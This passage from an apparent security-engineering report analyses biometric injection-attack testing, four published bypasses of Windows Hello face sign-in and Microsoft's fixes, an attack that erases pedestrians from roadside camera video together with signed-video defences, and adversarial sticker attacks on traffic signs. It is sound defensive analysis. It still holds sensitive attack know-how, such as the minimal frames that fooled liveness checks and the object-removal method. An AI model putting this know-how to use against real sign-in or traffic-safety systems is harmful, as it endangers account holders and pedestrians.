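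However many attempts a laboratory makes, the resulting bound applies only to the methods it tried. For example, an app that recognises virtual cameras from a list of names might block 300 attempts with two cameras on the list, then accept every video from a third that appeared a month later. The bound calculated from those attempts would be correct only for the two cameras tested. ISO/IEC gives a similar warning about physical fakes: error rates measured on one set can't be assumed to hold for another. It estimates that existing materials could produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake for fingerprints alone.

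iProov reports that its product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing. Forty days indicates a serious effort, but the bound depends on the number of attempts, and the value of the result depends on how much they differed. With 30 attempts the true rate could be nearly 10%, and with 3,000 it could be 0.1%, in both cases only for the attacks that the laboratory used.

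### Should everyone use the same list?

The committee's experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try. The 2025 draft gives six examples from a survey: software and hardware virtual cameras, phone emulators, external video capture cards, interception of an Android app's calls to the camera, and interception of data in transit. In June 2026, ISO/IEC's status page for *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed the standard as a working draft. iBeta's announcement gives 2027 as the planned publication year.

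A common list of attack methods would let a bank compare suppliers. Akif Khan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, says in ID Tech's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* that the lack of a standard had made this difficult. Without a list, a supplier can get a perfect score from a laboratory that tries only easy methods, and that score will look the same as one from a much harder test. A list also ensures that laboratories test the cheap, well-known tools that many fraudsters will try first.

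But suppliers can read the list too, and the cheapest way to pass is to recognise the particular programs on it, as the app with the list of names did. A supplier that paid for a more general defence might miss one listed program and fail, even though its product would do better against next year's tools. Fraudsters can also use the list to see which methods to avoid.

The requirement to include unlisted attacks reduces this problem, but the draft ties it to each product's security target, and each laboratory chooses its own unlisted attacks. A pass may therefore be harder to earn at one laboratory than at another. Reporting the results for published and unlisted attacks separately would be better. Every product would face the same published attacks, so those results would be comparable. The laboratory would add unlisted attacks that it changes regularly and keeps secret until the test, and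 these should include adaptive attacks.

Buyers also need to see failed test results. Under the draft, the developer decides whether to publish the report, so it could fail three times, fix only the weaknesses the laboratory found, and advertise the fourth result. A bank can ask for all the reports as a condition of the contract, along with the dates, software versions and methods tried. It can also require a new test when somebody publishes a method the laboratory hasn't tried.

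## Windows Hello face sign-in: four attacks and the changes that followed

A laboratory certificate covers the attacks that testers tried before a product went on sale, and Windows Hello shows what can happen afterwards. Microsoft launched it in 2015 to let people unlock a Windows computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2021) cites a Microsoft figure that 85% of Windows 10 users used it, although Microsoft did not disclose how many of them used their faces. Between 2017 and 2025, outside researchers published four ways to get past the face check, using a paper print, a false camera, an infrared screen and an edited database.

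### From the camera to the key

According to *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025), a typical Windows Hello module contains an infrared lamp, an infrared camera and an ordinary colour camera. The lamp works at 850 nanometres, slightly beyond what people can see, so it can light a face in a dark room without dazzling anyone. Infrared pictures also change little with daylight or make-up. Designers saw a security benefit too, because a video of the user on a phone screen hardly shows up in infrared.

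*Windows Hello for Business*, a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security company ERNW, describes how the business version of Windows Hello handles a sign-in. The sign-in screen asks the Windows Biometric Service to identify the person in front of the computer. The service collects frames from the camera, checks them for signs of a fake, and compares the face with the templates in its database. A template is a numerical description of a face, which Windows computes when the user enrols. If the service finds a match, it returns the account linked to that template, together with an electronic ticket.

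The ticket lets another part of Windows decrypt a small piece of stored data, which authorises use of the account's private key. A security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) protects this key and signs a message with it. The company's server checks the signature and lets the user in.

The signature shows that this computer used the right key, and it would be just as valid if the camera had been pointed at a sheet of paper. A later Insinuator post about the same system describes identifying the person and authenticating the account as loosely coupled. An attacker who can cause a false match therefore doesn't have to steal the key.

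### A printed picture in 2017

SySS, a German security-testing company, unlocked a Surface Pro 4 tablet with a printed picture of an enrolled user. The testers had to use an infrared photo taken from the front, adjust its brightness and contrast, and print it on a laser printer. According to Laptop Mag's *Windows Hello, Goodbye*, a fresh print was enough in almost all instances.

The designers evidently relied on printed photos looking wrong in infrared. An ordinary snapshot probably does, but a print made from an infrared photograph can have roughly the right shades. Packet Storm's *Microsoft Windows Hello Face Authentication Bypass*, which summarizes the finding, attributes the bypass to an "insecure implementation" in some versions of Windows 10.

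Microsoft's remedy was enhanced anti-spoofing, a stricter check that uses the colour camera as well as the infrared one. Microsoft must have introduced it before the attack became public, although Insinuator presents it as a response to SySS, because Digital Trends' *Older Windows 10 devices susceptible to Windows Hello face spoofing* reported at the time that the attack worked on upgraded computers whose hardware did not support the feature. SySS also got past it on the Surface with an older version of Windows 10.

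Security Affairs reported that the print still worked after an upgrade to a corrected version of Windows, until the user set up face recognition again from scratch. Presumably Windows kept using the template or settings from the old version. A tester who installed the new version on an empty laptop and then enrolled a colleague would have seen the attack fail, and might have declared the problem solved even though the attack still worked on upgraded laptops. The re-test should have included an upgraded computer with an old enrolment.

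Computers with unsuitable cameras could not use the stricter check. On other computers it remained optional, and Hu and colleagues found it still switched off by default when they began their own attack in 2024.

### A false camera in 2021

Omer Tsarfati and his colleagues at CyberArk, an identity-security software company, replaced the camera. Windows Hello accepted external USB cameras. When somebody plugs in a USB device, it sends the computer a description of itself, which the USB standard gives the computer no way to verify. CyberArk's device identified itself as a compatible camera and then sent stored pictures. This is an injection attack, like those that fraudsters carry out with virtual cameras on their own phones, but here the attacker needs access to somebody else's computer.

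Tsarfati experimented to find the minimum the device had to send. The computer unlocked when the device sent genuine infrared frames of the user and colour frames of the cartoon character SpongeBob, so Windows was ignoring the colour stream. One infrared frame alone failed, but one infrared frame and one completely black frame succeeded. Tsarfati suspects, but did not test, that a liveness check compared successive frames for changes. If he is right, any change was enough to pass the check.

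Tsarfati points out that a false keyboard would be much less useful to an attacker, who would still have to know what to type. A face is on public view, but the attacker needs an infrared picture of it. Tsarfati suggests carrying an infrared camera past the user or leaving one in a lift. He also believed that someone could convert a colour photograph into an infrared one, but did not try it. CyberArk had no evidence that anybody had used the attack. It thought the likely targets were people such as journalists, activists and employees with access to valuable secrets.

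CyberArk reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 March 2021. Microsoft acknowledged it on 28 April and met the researchers the next day. On 3 June it asked them to confirm that limiting external cameras would prevent the attack. It released a patch for the flaw, listed as CVE-2021-34466, on 13 July, 112 days after the report.

After the patch, Windows accepts only trusted cameras for face sign-in. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) explains how a camera becomes trusted. People who had already enrolled their faces had to enter their PIN once after the update. For people who enrolled later, Windows automatically trusted the camera they used to enrol. An attacker who plugs an untrusted camera into a locked laptop should therefore be unable to sign in with it.

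On 4 August, the first day of the conference where CyberArk presented the attack, Tsarfati added a caveat to his article that someone could still get in by duplicating an external camera the computer already trusted, because of how Windows established trust. He did not give the details, but his main complaint had been that a computer identifies a USB device by the description the device supplies. If the trusted-camera list also relies on that description, anyone who can read a trusted camera's identifier can copy it, as with the number plates on the car park's list.

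The remaining risk depends on the user's equipment. If a laptop trusts only its built-in camera, there is no trusted external camera for an attacker to duplicate. A desktop computer with an external webcam is more exposed. Microsoft offers a setting that blocks external cameras for face sign-in but still allows them for video calls. This suits a laptop that its owner sometimes connects to a webcam at the office, but it would disable face sign-in on a desktop without a built-in camera.

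Insinuator lists the attack as mitigated by this setting, but that is true only where someone has turned it on. Tsarfati wanted the computer to verify the camera's integrity before trusting it. The camera would then need a secret that a copy doesn't have, as it would in a system that signs video.

### An infrared screen in 2025

In April 2025, Microsoft patched another flaw in the face check, CVE-2025-26644. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) attributes it to "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations", which suggests a pattern computed to mislead the model. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that fits that description well. It uses transparent ink that absorbs infrared light to put patches on faces, and its average success rate in physical tests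 was 82.46%. But the tests were on research models, and the method needed the model's confidence score for each identity, which the Windows sign-in screen doesn't show.

A different group reported the flaw that Microsoft patched. Microsoft's advisory credits Hu Bowen, Wang Kuo and Chang Chip-Hong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, whose paper *Red Bleed* gives the same CVE number. They used a presentation attack, showing the infrared camera a video of the enrolled user's face rather than computing a misleading pattern. An analyst who relied on Microsoft's wording might train the recogniser on altered faces, even though the recogniser had identified the face correctly.

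Hu and colleagues spent less than $400 adapting an ordinary liquid-crystal display to work in infrared for the attack. This disproved the assumption that nobody has such a screen. The assumption sounds reasonable because people could not see the picture and companies have little reason to sell one. The researchers discovered the weakness by accident, while looking for a better way to recognise masks.

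They tested it on 22 volunteers of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, with camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo, and the infrared videos unlocked the computer for every volunteer. If the volunteers had been a random sample of users, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the attack works on at least 87% of users. The sample was not random, but the result is still strong evidence that the weakness was general.

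Hu and colleagues also tested whether a colour picture can replace an infrared one, a question Tsarfati had left open. They trained a model to convert colour images of a face into infrared images. When its training data included nine matched pairs of colour and infrared pictures of the target, the videos it produced succeeded in 430 of 440 attempts on the HP module. All ten failures involved one white American volunteer, possibly because nearly everyone in the training data was Asian. With a single pair, the success rate fell to 61.25%. The attacker still needed at least one infrared picture of the target, so photographs from social media would not have been enough.

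The researchers notified Microsoft and the three manufacturers on 25 September 2024. The manufacturers left the fix to Microsoft, which confirmed the behaviour in January 2025 and planned a patch for June. Microsoft released the patch early, on 8 April.

Nearly four years earlier, Tsarfati had used a cartoon to show that Windows ignored the colour camera. Microsoft had some reason not to act on this in 2021, because a colour check would have done little to stop a false camera, which can send a colour picture of the user as easily as a cartoon. But the finding was also relevant to other attacks. If someone had listed "an infrared face is sufficient" as a separate assumption in the threat model, a tester could have asked what else might show the camera an infrared face.

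Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and thought exploitation less likely. It scored 5.1 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score includes serious harm to integrity but none to confidentiality, which is odd because someone who signs in as the user can normally read the user's files. Adding serious harm to confidentiality would raise the score to 6.7, still in the medium band.

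After the patch, Hu and colleagues published their hardware design and code so that others could repeat the work. As with the attack on the car's camera cable, publication makes this much easier. Assuming moderate access to an unpatched laptop, an attack that required an expert, six months and a purpose-built screen would score 34 points on the car standard's scale, or very low feasibility. Repeating it with a proficient attacker, a week and specialised equipment would score 12, or high feasibility. The researchers were particularly concerned about computers kept off every network, because these often receive updates late and the attack needs no internet connection.

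### What the colour requirement cost

Since the April update to Windows 11, face recognition "requires color cameras to see a visible face when signing in", according to Microsoft's release notes (2025). This requirement resembles enhanced anti-spoofing, which had blocked the infrared-screen attack whenever Hu and colleagues enabled that setting. Their screen gave the colour camera no usable picture of a face.

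A dark room has the same effect on a genuine user. In *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark*, journalist Zac Bowden reports that he could unlock his Surface Laptop 7 in the dark before the update, but afterwards had to turn on a light or brighten the screen. TechRadar's *Can't securely login to your PC using facial recognition anymore* describes a similar problem for people who keep a privacy shutter closed over the webcam and now have to open it to sign in.

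Many users did not know why this was happening. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark* complains that Microsoft had buried the change in its release notes. Microsoft did not add the explanation to the Windows 10 notes until 12 June, more than two months after releasing the patch, according to the change log in its *April 8, 2025—KB5055518 (OS Builds 19044.5737 and 19045.5737)* (2025). heise online's *Windows* told readers that their hardware was not wearing out.

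The total inconvenience may be small. Suppose a company's employees sign in 10,000 times a day, and 2% of those sign-ins happen in the dark. If entering a PIN takes five seconds longer, the company loses about 17 minutes of working time a day. But the inconvenience falls mainly on people who work at night, and they have the strongest reason to look for a way round the change.

Sign-in by infrared alone works again if the user disables the colour camera in the Windows hardware settings. Bowden got this to work, but it left him without a webcam for video calls. Windows evidently drops the new requirement when it finds no active colour camera, so the infrared screen would presumably work on such a computer too. A thief cannot easily change the setting on a locked laptop, but the owner may already have done so. A company that wants the benefit of the patch should therefore check its laptops for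 disabled cameras.

Microsoft does not say in its notes whether Windows compares the colour face with the infrared one or only checks that some face is visible. Hu and colleagues advise anyone repeating their experiment to use a version of Windows from before the patch, which implies that the original attack no longer works. Because the check is unknown, this tells us little about fakes that both cameras can see, such as the 2017 paper print, whose grey face is visible in ordinary light.

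More expensive hardware can avoid some of this trade-off. Apple's Face ID projects a pattern of invisible light onto the face to measure depth, so it can detect a flat screen in the dark. Hu and colleagues consider such systems resistant to their attack. Microsoft could not add depth sensors to millions of existing laptops with an update, but most of them already had a colour camera.

### Swapped faces in the template store

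ERNW researchers Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald found a weakness in the database of templates. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funded most of the work. They used a computer on which a local administrator and a user with a company network account had both enrolled their faces. With administrator rights, they swapped the account identifiers attached to the two templates. Each person's face then unlocked the other's account.

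Microsoft encrypts the templates, but this did not stop the attack. When Windows encrypts data for an ordinary user, it derives the key from the user's password. The biometric service runs under the system's own account, for which nobody types a password. According to Insinuator, the computer therefore stores everything needed to derive the key, and an administrator can reach it. The database also contains a hash, a short value computed from its contents to reveal changes, but anyone who can decrypt the encrypted part can replace the hash too. The designers had assumed that only the biometric service would write to the database.

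At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, David and Osswald showed a version of the attack that no longer required the attacker to have enrolled on the target computer. According to TechSpot, one of them enrolled his face on a separate laptop, moved the template to his colleague's computer, and signed in to the colleague's account.

Microsoft replied that the attacks "require an attacker to have obtained prior administrative access to a target system". This is a serious objection, because an administrator can already install software that records what the user does. ERNW also mentions a 2024 attack in which Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn used administrator rights to decrypt the stored data that authorises the key. They could then sign in as any enrolled user without changing a template, so better protection of the template database would not have stopped them.

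The objection is weaker when the local administrator and the victim have different powers. A support technician may administer one shared computer, while a finance manager who enrolled on it can approve payments throughout the company. If the technician signs in as the manager, the company's server receives a valid signature and logs the sign-in under the manager's name. The technician, who had administrator rights on only one computer, now has the manager's rights on the network. The finding matters much less for a home computer with a single owner.

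ERNW also concluded that the TPM would add little protection for the templates. The chip has limited memory, though Windows could keep only the key there and store the encrypted templates on disk. More seriously, Windows has to read the templates before it has identified the user, so it must be able to do so without a secret from the user, and an administrator can then do the same. A PIN avoids this problem because the user supplies something that the computer does not store. Researchers have studied ways to obtain a key from the face, but ERNW expects that this would require a massive redesign of Windows Hello.

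ERNW suspected that Microsoft would not change the ordinary version, because it had left similar problems unresolved and already offered a more secure alternative.

### What Enhanced Sign-in Security isolates

The alternative is Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS). Ordinary Windows Hello compares faces inside the operating system, which an administrator controls. ESS moves the comparison into memory that the processor's virtualisation features separate from the rest of Windows. Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes this as a change in what the system trusts.

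The isolated software also has its own secure channel to the TPM. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that the two set up this channel using information that the TPM shares when the computer starts. After a successful match, the isolated software uses the channel to authorise the key, so a program elsewhere in Windows should be unable to falsely report a match.

The table compares ESS with the two earlier changes. The ESS entries for the false camera and the edited templates follow Microsoft's statements. The other entries are judgements based on how the attacks work.

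| Attack | Trusted-camera list | Visible face required | Enhanced Sign-in Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared picture on paper | No effect | Uncertain, because the print is also visible in colour | No clear effect |
| False USB camera | Stops unknown cameras, but perhaps not a copy of a trusted one | Little effect, because the device also supplies the colour picture | Protects |
| Infrared screen | No effect | Stops the original attack | No clear effect |
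| Edited templates | No effect | No effect | Protects |

ESS protects the data after it leaves the camera, so it has no obvious defence against a false face shown to a genuine camera. Bowden's laptop is a Copilot+ PC, and Microsoft says that all Copilot+ PCs have ESS switched on by default. The laptop still lost the ability to unlock in the dark, so Microsoft apparently did not regard ESS as a substitute for the colour requirement.

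Microsoft's hardware requirements include a TPM 2.0, support for the isolated memory, a compatible infrared camera with ESS built into its firmware, and certain chipsets. The manufacturer must also describe the built-in camera in a table in the computer's firmware. A company cannot add all this to an old laptop with an update.

ESS is therefore standard on Copilot+ PCs in 2026, but on other computers it depends on what the manufacturer installed and enabled. TechSpot reports that many business computers had it switched off in 2025, and Osswald noted that some fairly recent computers with AMD processors did not meet the requirements. Buyers who need the protection should ask whether the exact model supports ESS, then check that it is switched on in the computers they receive.

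Microsoft's *Using third-party fingerprint readers and cameras with Windows Hello* tells users to switch ESS off if they want to sign in with an external device. In the version of the switch that Neowin's *Microsoft* describes, the wording refers to signing in with external devices instead, so turning it off enables ESS. An administrator who tells employees to "turn it off" may get opposite results on different computers.

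Microsoft has since made ESS work with some external fingerprint readers on recent versions of Windows 11, as Petri's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-In Security Now Supports External Fingerprint Readers* reports. That helps desktop users who are willing to sign in by fingerprint. Those who use an ordinary external camera still have to give up ESS, which leaves them with the trusted-camera list and the risk of a duplicated camera.

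The claims about ESS also need testing by people who know how it works. David and Osswald attacked Windows Hello without ESS, and they base their opinion that ESS mitigates the problem on its design. A re-test would start with the edited database and the false camera. It should also cover an administrator who switches ESS off before attacking and so doesn't need to break it.

### When the alternative is a PIN

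TechSpot reports that the researchers recommended a PIN instead of face sign-in for companies without ESS. A PIN makes sense against an administrator who edits templates, because it is not in the database. It also stops the attacks that use a paper print, a false camera or an infrared screen, but only if the company disables face sign-in rather than just encouraging people to use the PIN.

A PIN has weaknesses of its own. Somebody can watch the user type it, and because it is usually short, its security depends on the computer limiting the number of wrong guesses. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an attack that uses extra hardware to guess Windows Hello PINs by exploiting the protected counters in a laptop's flash memory. On one AMD laptop, the researchers tried 236 PINs in 57 minutes, about one every 14.5 seconds.

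At that speed, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 40 hours, which is practical for someone who has stolen the laptop. Trying every six-digit PIN would take about 168 days, though the thief would find the right one in half that time on average. These figures come from a demonstration on one computer, so they could differ considerably on another model.

People who use face sign-in are also exposed to this attack, because Windows offers the PIN when the camera does not recognise them. Since April 2025, face sign-in has not worked in dark rooms, so they need the PIN there too. A thief with the right equipment can ignore the camera and attack the PIN, so a company that buys laptops with ESS should still require a long PIN.

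## Tampering with the video from roadside cameras

To use CyberArk's false camera, an attacker must be able to plug it into the laptop. A roadside camera sends its video over a network, so an intruder may be able to alter it remotely. At junctions equipped for connected vehicles, a computer near the camera detects pedestrians in the video, and a radio unit signals to approaching cars whether the crossing is clear. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection attack that removes the pedestrians from the video before it reaches the detector.

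### How a pedestrian disappears

The study assumes the attacker has already broken into the roadside computer or can change the video on its way there. The attacker needs no knowledge of the junction's detector. An earlier attack called HitM also intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, but Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, class it as white-box.

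The attacker's program first runs its own object detector, which draws a box around each person. For each box, it finds the most recent earlier frame with nobody in that area and copies the background from it. If there is no such frame, it leaves the person in the picture. Otherwise, it blends the copy into its surroundings, trying several border widths and keeping the one with the least visible seam. It then passes on the rebuilt frame.

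Other programs fill such gaps by inpainting, in which a model generates a plausible background, but this is slow on high-resolution video. Copying is faster and fills the gap with an image of the real road.

### Tests on recorded video

Hasan and colleagues used 28 daytime recordings from a junction on a test network in Clemson, South Carolina, rather than attacking a live installation. They took one frame every two seconds, which gave them 191 frames at each of two resolutions, and tested two widely used detectors, YOLO26 and Faster R-CNN.

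| Detector | Resolution | Reduction in detections | Frames with every pedestrian hidden | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% | About 0.074 s |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% | About 0.097 s |
| Faster R-CNN | Both | About 87% | 70.55–74.69% | Up to 0.172 s |

The success rates exclude frames in which the detector had found nobody before the tampering, and frames with no clean background to copy. An attacker could make the second kind rarer by watching the junction for a while beforehand.

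Some attacks failed at the higher resolution because the detector found more people, including some who stood where the program had no clean background. In a few other frames, the detector found somebody it had previously missed in a part of the picture the program had not altered. Faster R-CNN often misidentified scenery as people, and it did so again when the program replaced that scenery with an earlier picture of it. The attack's lower success rate against Faster R-CNN is therefore a poor measure of how many real pedestrians would stay visible.

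The researchers appear to have used the same detector to find the pedestrians and to check that they no longer appeared in the video. A different detector at another junction might detect people the attacker's program had missed, so the attack could be less effective there.

Sampling one frame every two seconds also cannot show whether a pedestrian would flicker in and out of continuous video. Suppose the removal fails at random in 5.5% of frames and the junction analyses ten frames a second. A pedestrian would show up about once every two seconds. A system that warns drivers after a single detection would still work fairly well, but one that needs three detections in a row would take about ten minutes on average to warn them. In practice, failures probably come in runs, because a person who is hard to remove from one frame is likely to be hard to remove from the next.

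Speed is another obstacle for the attacker. Hasan and colleagues cite a limit of 100 milliseconds for safety-critical messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. With YOLO26 the attack stays just inside that limit, but the junction's own detector also needs time. If it takes 40 milliseconds, even the fastest version of the attack brings the total to 114. The attack times come from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that a roadside cabinet is unlikely to contain. An attacker might have to send the video elsewhere for editing and back, which would add more delay.

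Three existing forensic models, which look for signs of editing, scored close to chance. Several of their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were about 0.67. When half the frames are altered, a program that labels every frame as altered gets the same score. A model trained on this kind of editing might do better. The study did not test human viewers, so its claim that people might miss the changes is plausible but unproven.

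### Why a fixed camera helps the attacker

A camera on a pole shows the same piece of road in the same part of the picture all day. Background from a few seconds ago therefore fits into the current frame with very little adjustment, and the light has usually not changed much. In video from a moving car, the background behind a pedestrian changes constantly, so a rectangle copied from an earlier frame would show the wrong piece of road.

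The method can still leave clues. A person's long shadow may extend beyond the box and remain on the road even though the person no longer appears. The program in the study also detected only people, so the background it copied could include part of a car that had since driven away.

If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the video before it reaches both the detector and the control room, the detector reports an empty crossing and the operator sees one too, so nothing looks wrong. The operator may have no other view of the junction, and would need a second camera or somebody there to discover the pedestrian.

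If the attacker edits the video on the roadside computer, however, the control room may still receive the original over a separate connection. An attacker who controls that computer could also delete the detections or send a false "clear" message without editing any video. For suppressing a warning, this simpler attack dominates object removal in Breier and Hou's sense. Object removal is worth the extra work mainly when the attacker must also deceive whoever watches the video or examines the recording later.

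### How realistic the access is

The car's camera cable was hard to attack largely because the attacker needed time alone with the car. An attacker may not need that kind of access to a networked camera. *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras*, a July 2026 advisory from the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD), reported that at least one Russian service was systematically spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries and Ukraine. The agencies say getting in is often fairly easy because many cameras have default passwords, outdated software and factory settings.

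The number of vulnerable cameras is harder to establish. The Hacker News' *Russian Intelligence Hacks IP Cameras to Spy on Military Logistics* (2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 45,386 cameras in the Netherlands that anyone could reach from the internet. Of these, 1,992 ran a service whose version matched a flaw that attackers are known to have used, but only 541 had such a flaw in the camera software itself. A matching version does not prove that an intruder could use the flaw on that camera. The Dutch services had confirmed only a small number of break-ins, on military transport routes.

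These intruders watched the video, but the advisory does not report that they changed it. Watching may take only a password, while altering live video requires control of the camera, the roadside computer or the connection between them. NBÚ's *Varovanie* (2026), a warning from Slovakia's National Security Authority about several types of roadside speed camera, describes a case that comes closer to such control. The authority examined one camera on loan and found weakly secured software and preconfigured remote access that the user could not fully inspect or change. Paganini (2026), in *Slovakia Warns of Cyber Risks in Road Speed Cameras*, notes that the authority did not claim to have proved that anyone had built in a backdoor. TASR's *Opposition Again Calls on Interior Minister to Resign Over Radar Cameras* reports that the interior ministry told the supplier to remove both cameras from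 a trial.

Together these cases make it credible that an attacker could get access to the video, but neither is an example of tampering. A threat model for a junction should rate the chance that somebody can watch the video separately from the chance that somebody can change it, and should treat watching as likely if the camera is on the internet with its factory password.

### Signing the frames

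The broken assumption is that the video reaching the detector is what the camera recorded a moment ago. A designer can test this with a secret key inside the camera. For frame number $n$, the camera computes a hash $h(I_n)$ of the picture and signs it together with the frame number and the time $t_n$:

$$\sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(h(I_n),\, n,\, t_n\big).$$

The receiver checks each frame's signature with the camera's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. It also checks that the frame number $n$ is one higher than in the previous frame and that the timestamp $t_n$ is recent. If an attacker edits a pedestrian out of a frame, the frame's hash no longer matches the signed one. If the attacker replays yesterday's video of an empty crossing, the signatures are valid but the timestamps are old. Swapped frames have numbers in the wrong order.

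ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for networked cameras, has developed a common format for signed video. According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, manufacturers can already test a release candidate, and the final version should follow at the end of 2026. The camera maker Axis has its own version. Its *Signed video* describes signatures embedded in the compressed video, and Axis gives each camera its own key in protected storage.

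Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), a camera hashes every frame but normally signs the list of hashes once per group of frames. Each group in compressed video starts with a complete picture, followed by frames that mostly store changes. The signed data also includes the group's start and end times, a counter, and a hash that links the group to the previous one, so an attacker can't rearrange the groups unnoticed.

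### What signing costs

Signing by group saves work, but the receiver can't verify the first frame until the group has ended and the camera has finished signing. ONVIF recommends dividing groups that last longer than five seconds. With a five-second group, a car at 50 km/h travels about 69 metres before the receiver can verify the first frame. That delay hardly matters to an investigator who examines a recording the next day, which is the use ONVIF emphasises, but it is far too long for a pedestrian warning.

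Signing each frame would shorten the wait if the camera's security chip is fast enough. A chip that needs 50 milliseconds per signature can sign at most 20 frames a second, and each signature takes up half of the 100-millisecond limit. The camera and receiver could instead share a secret key and use it to compute a short check value for each frame, which is much faster than signing. But anyone who stole the receiver's copy of the key could forge video, and the check values would be weaker evidence in court than signatures. A junction could use check values for live warnings and ONVIF signatures for its recordings.

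Signing the video adds only a modest amount of data. At 30 frames a second, storing a typical 32-byte hash for each frame adds about 7.7 kilobits per second, plus the signatures and certificates. ONVIF allows cameras to omit the list of hashes, but the receiver then can't identify which frame in a group is wrong or missing.

Managing the keys may take more effort. The video carries certificates for the camera's public key, but these depend on the manufacturer's root certificate, which the operator has to obtain separately and install. A valid certificate shows that the video comes from a genuine camera, but not that the camera is at this junction. The operator therefore also needs a list that matches each key to a location, and somebody has to update it whenever a technician replaces a camera.

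### What a signature cannot prove

As with the car's camera link, signatures don't protect against altered software in the camera or a false scene in front of the lens. Attestation, as used on phones, could reveal the altered software but not the false scene.

Someone who steals a camera's signing key can sign fake video without the camera, and roadside equipment is easy to reach. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* describes how a group took down a number-plate camera above a road, copied its storage, and found an encryption key in a section the manufacturer had left unencrypted. That key unlocked stored videos and did not sign anything, but a signing key stored the same way would have been just as exposed.

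Where the video is checked also matters, because an attacker who controls the roadside computer can swap frames after the check. Checking in the control room would protect the operator's view, but not the warning that the roadside computer sends to cars.

An attacker can also remove the signatures. ONVIF accepts this, and its software would label the result "not signed". Axis' *Signed Video* explains that users can switch signing on or off for a channel or a single stream. A receiver that accepts unsigned video, perhaps because some older cameras can't sign, therefore lets the attacker easily bypass the protection.

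### A re-test for the video stream

Hasan and colleagues leave cryptographic protection to future work, so they have not tested their attack against signed video. A re-test would begin with their attack and then try to defeat the checks. ONVIF's software labels video as authentic, authentic with missing parts, not signed, or not authentic. Old recordings are supposed to pass, so it has no label for genuine video that arrives too late, and the junction's software needs its own time check.

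The table sets out a re-test for an invented junction where the video runs at 30 frames a second and each frame carries a check value. Whenever the software can't rely on the video, it must alert the operator and send cars the message "no information", never "clear".

| Fault | What the tester does | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Altered frame | Removes a pedestrian but keeps the original check value | Reject the frame and send "no information" |
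| Altered frame, no check value | Removes both the pedestrian and the check value | The same, with no fallback to unprotected video |
| Repeated frame | Sends a genuine frame twice | Ignore the copy and record the fault |
| Repeated recording | Breaks the connection, then plays yesterday's video of an empty crossing | Reject every frame and send "no information" |
| Delayed frames | Increases the delay by 10 milliseconds a minute | Send "no information" once frames are more than 100 milliseconds old |
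| One missing frame | Drops a single frame | Continue and record the gap |
| Many missing frames | Drops only the frames that show a pedestrian | Send "no information" after three in a row or ten in a minute |
| Frames in the wrong order | Swaps two frames | Reject the frame that arrives late and record the fault |
| Wrong camera | Connects a genuine camera from another junction | Reject every frame and send "no information" |

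The software has to tolerate a few missing frames because networks lose data even when nobody is attacking them. If the connection loses one frame in 100,000, this camera loses about 26 a day. Shutting down for ten seconds each time would stop warnings for more than four minutes a day, and an operator who received 26 false alarms might start to ignore them. Two missing frames in a row leave a gap of about a tenth of a second, which is too short to hide someone crossing the road.

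The tester should also try to change the receiver's clock, since a receiver whose clock was set back a day would accept yesterday's video. To measure how often the software raises a false alarm, the tester could run the system for a week without tampering, including at night and in heavy rain.

Even if the junction passes every test, an attacker can still turn the warnings off by corrupting the video. Drivers would then have to rely on their own eyes, as they do at most junctions, which is much safer than a false "clear". The owner could accept this as residual risk or add a radar with its own connection, so that the warnings would still work without the video.

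## Altered traffic signs, from the laboratory to cars on sale

An attacker may need only a ladder to alter a road sign, whereas removing a pedestrian from a junction's video requires control of a computer or the connection to it. Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, which reads signs through the front camera and shows them to the driver, and some cars also slow down or stop in response. In 2017 and 2018, researchers made image classifiers misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it, and news sites warned that the same trick could confuse self-driving cars.

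Most cars on sale were harder to fool in this way than the classifiers. One likely reason is that they store signs they have already recognised. This makes attacks on real signs harder, but it also makes it easier to make a car detect a sign that does not exist.

### One pattern for every view

Someone who edits digital pictures can compute a different change for each one. A sticker stays the same as the car approaches, so a single pattern has to work from thirty metres and from five, in sun and in shade. The usual way to compute such a pattern is expectation over transformation, which Anish Athalye and three colleagues published in 2017. The attacker looks for the pattern that causes the greatest average error over many possible views:

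$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x+M\cdot\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the unaltered sign and $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds. The mask $M$ is 1 wherever the attacker can print or stick something and 0 everywhere else. The transformation $t$ produces one possible view of the altered sign by shrinking, tilting or darkening it, and $T$ is the range of views the attacker expects, with a probability for each. As before, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, which measures the model's error. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and minimises the average loss instead.

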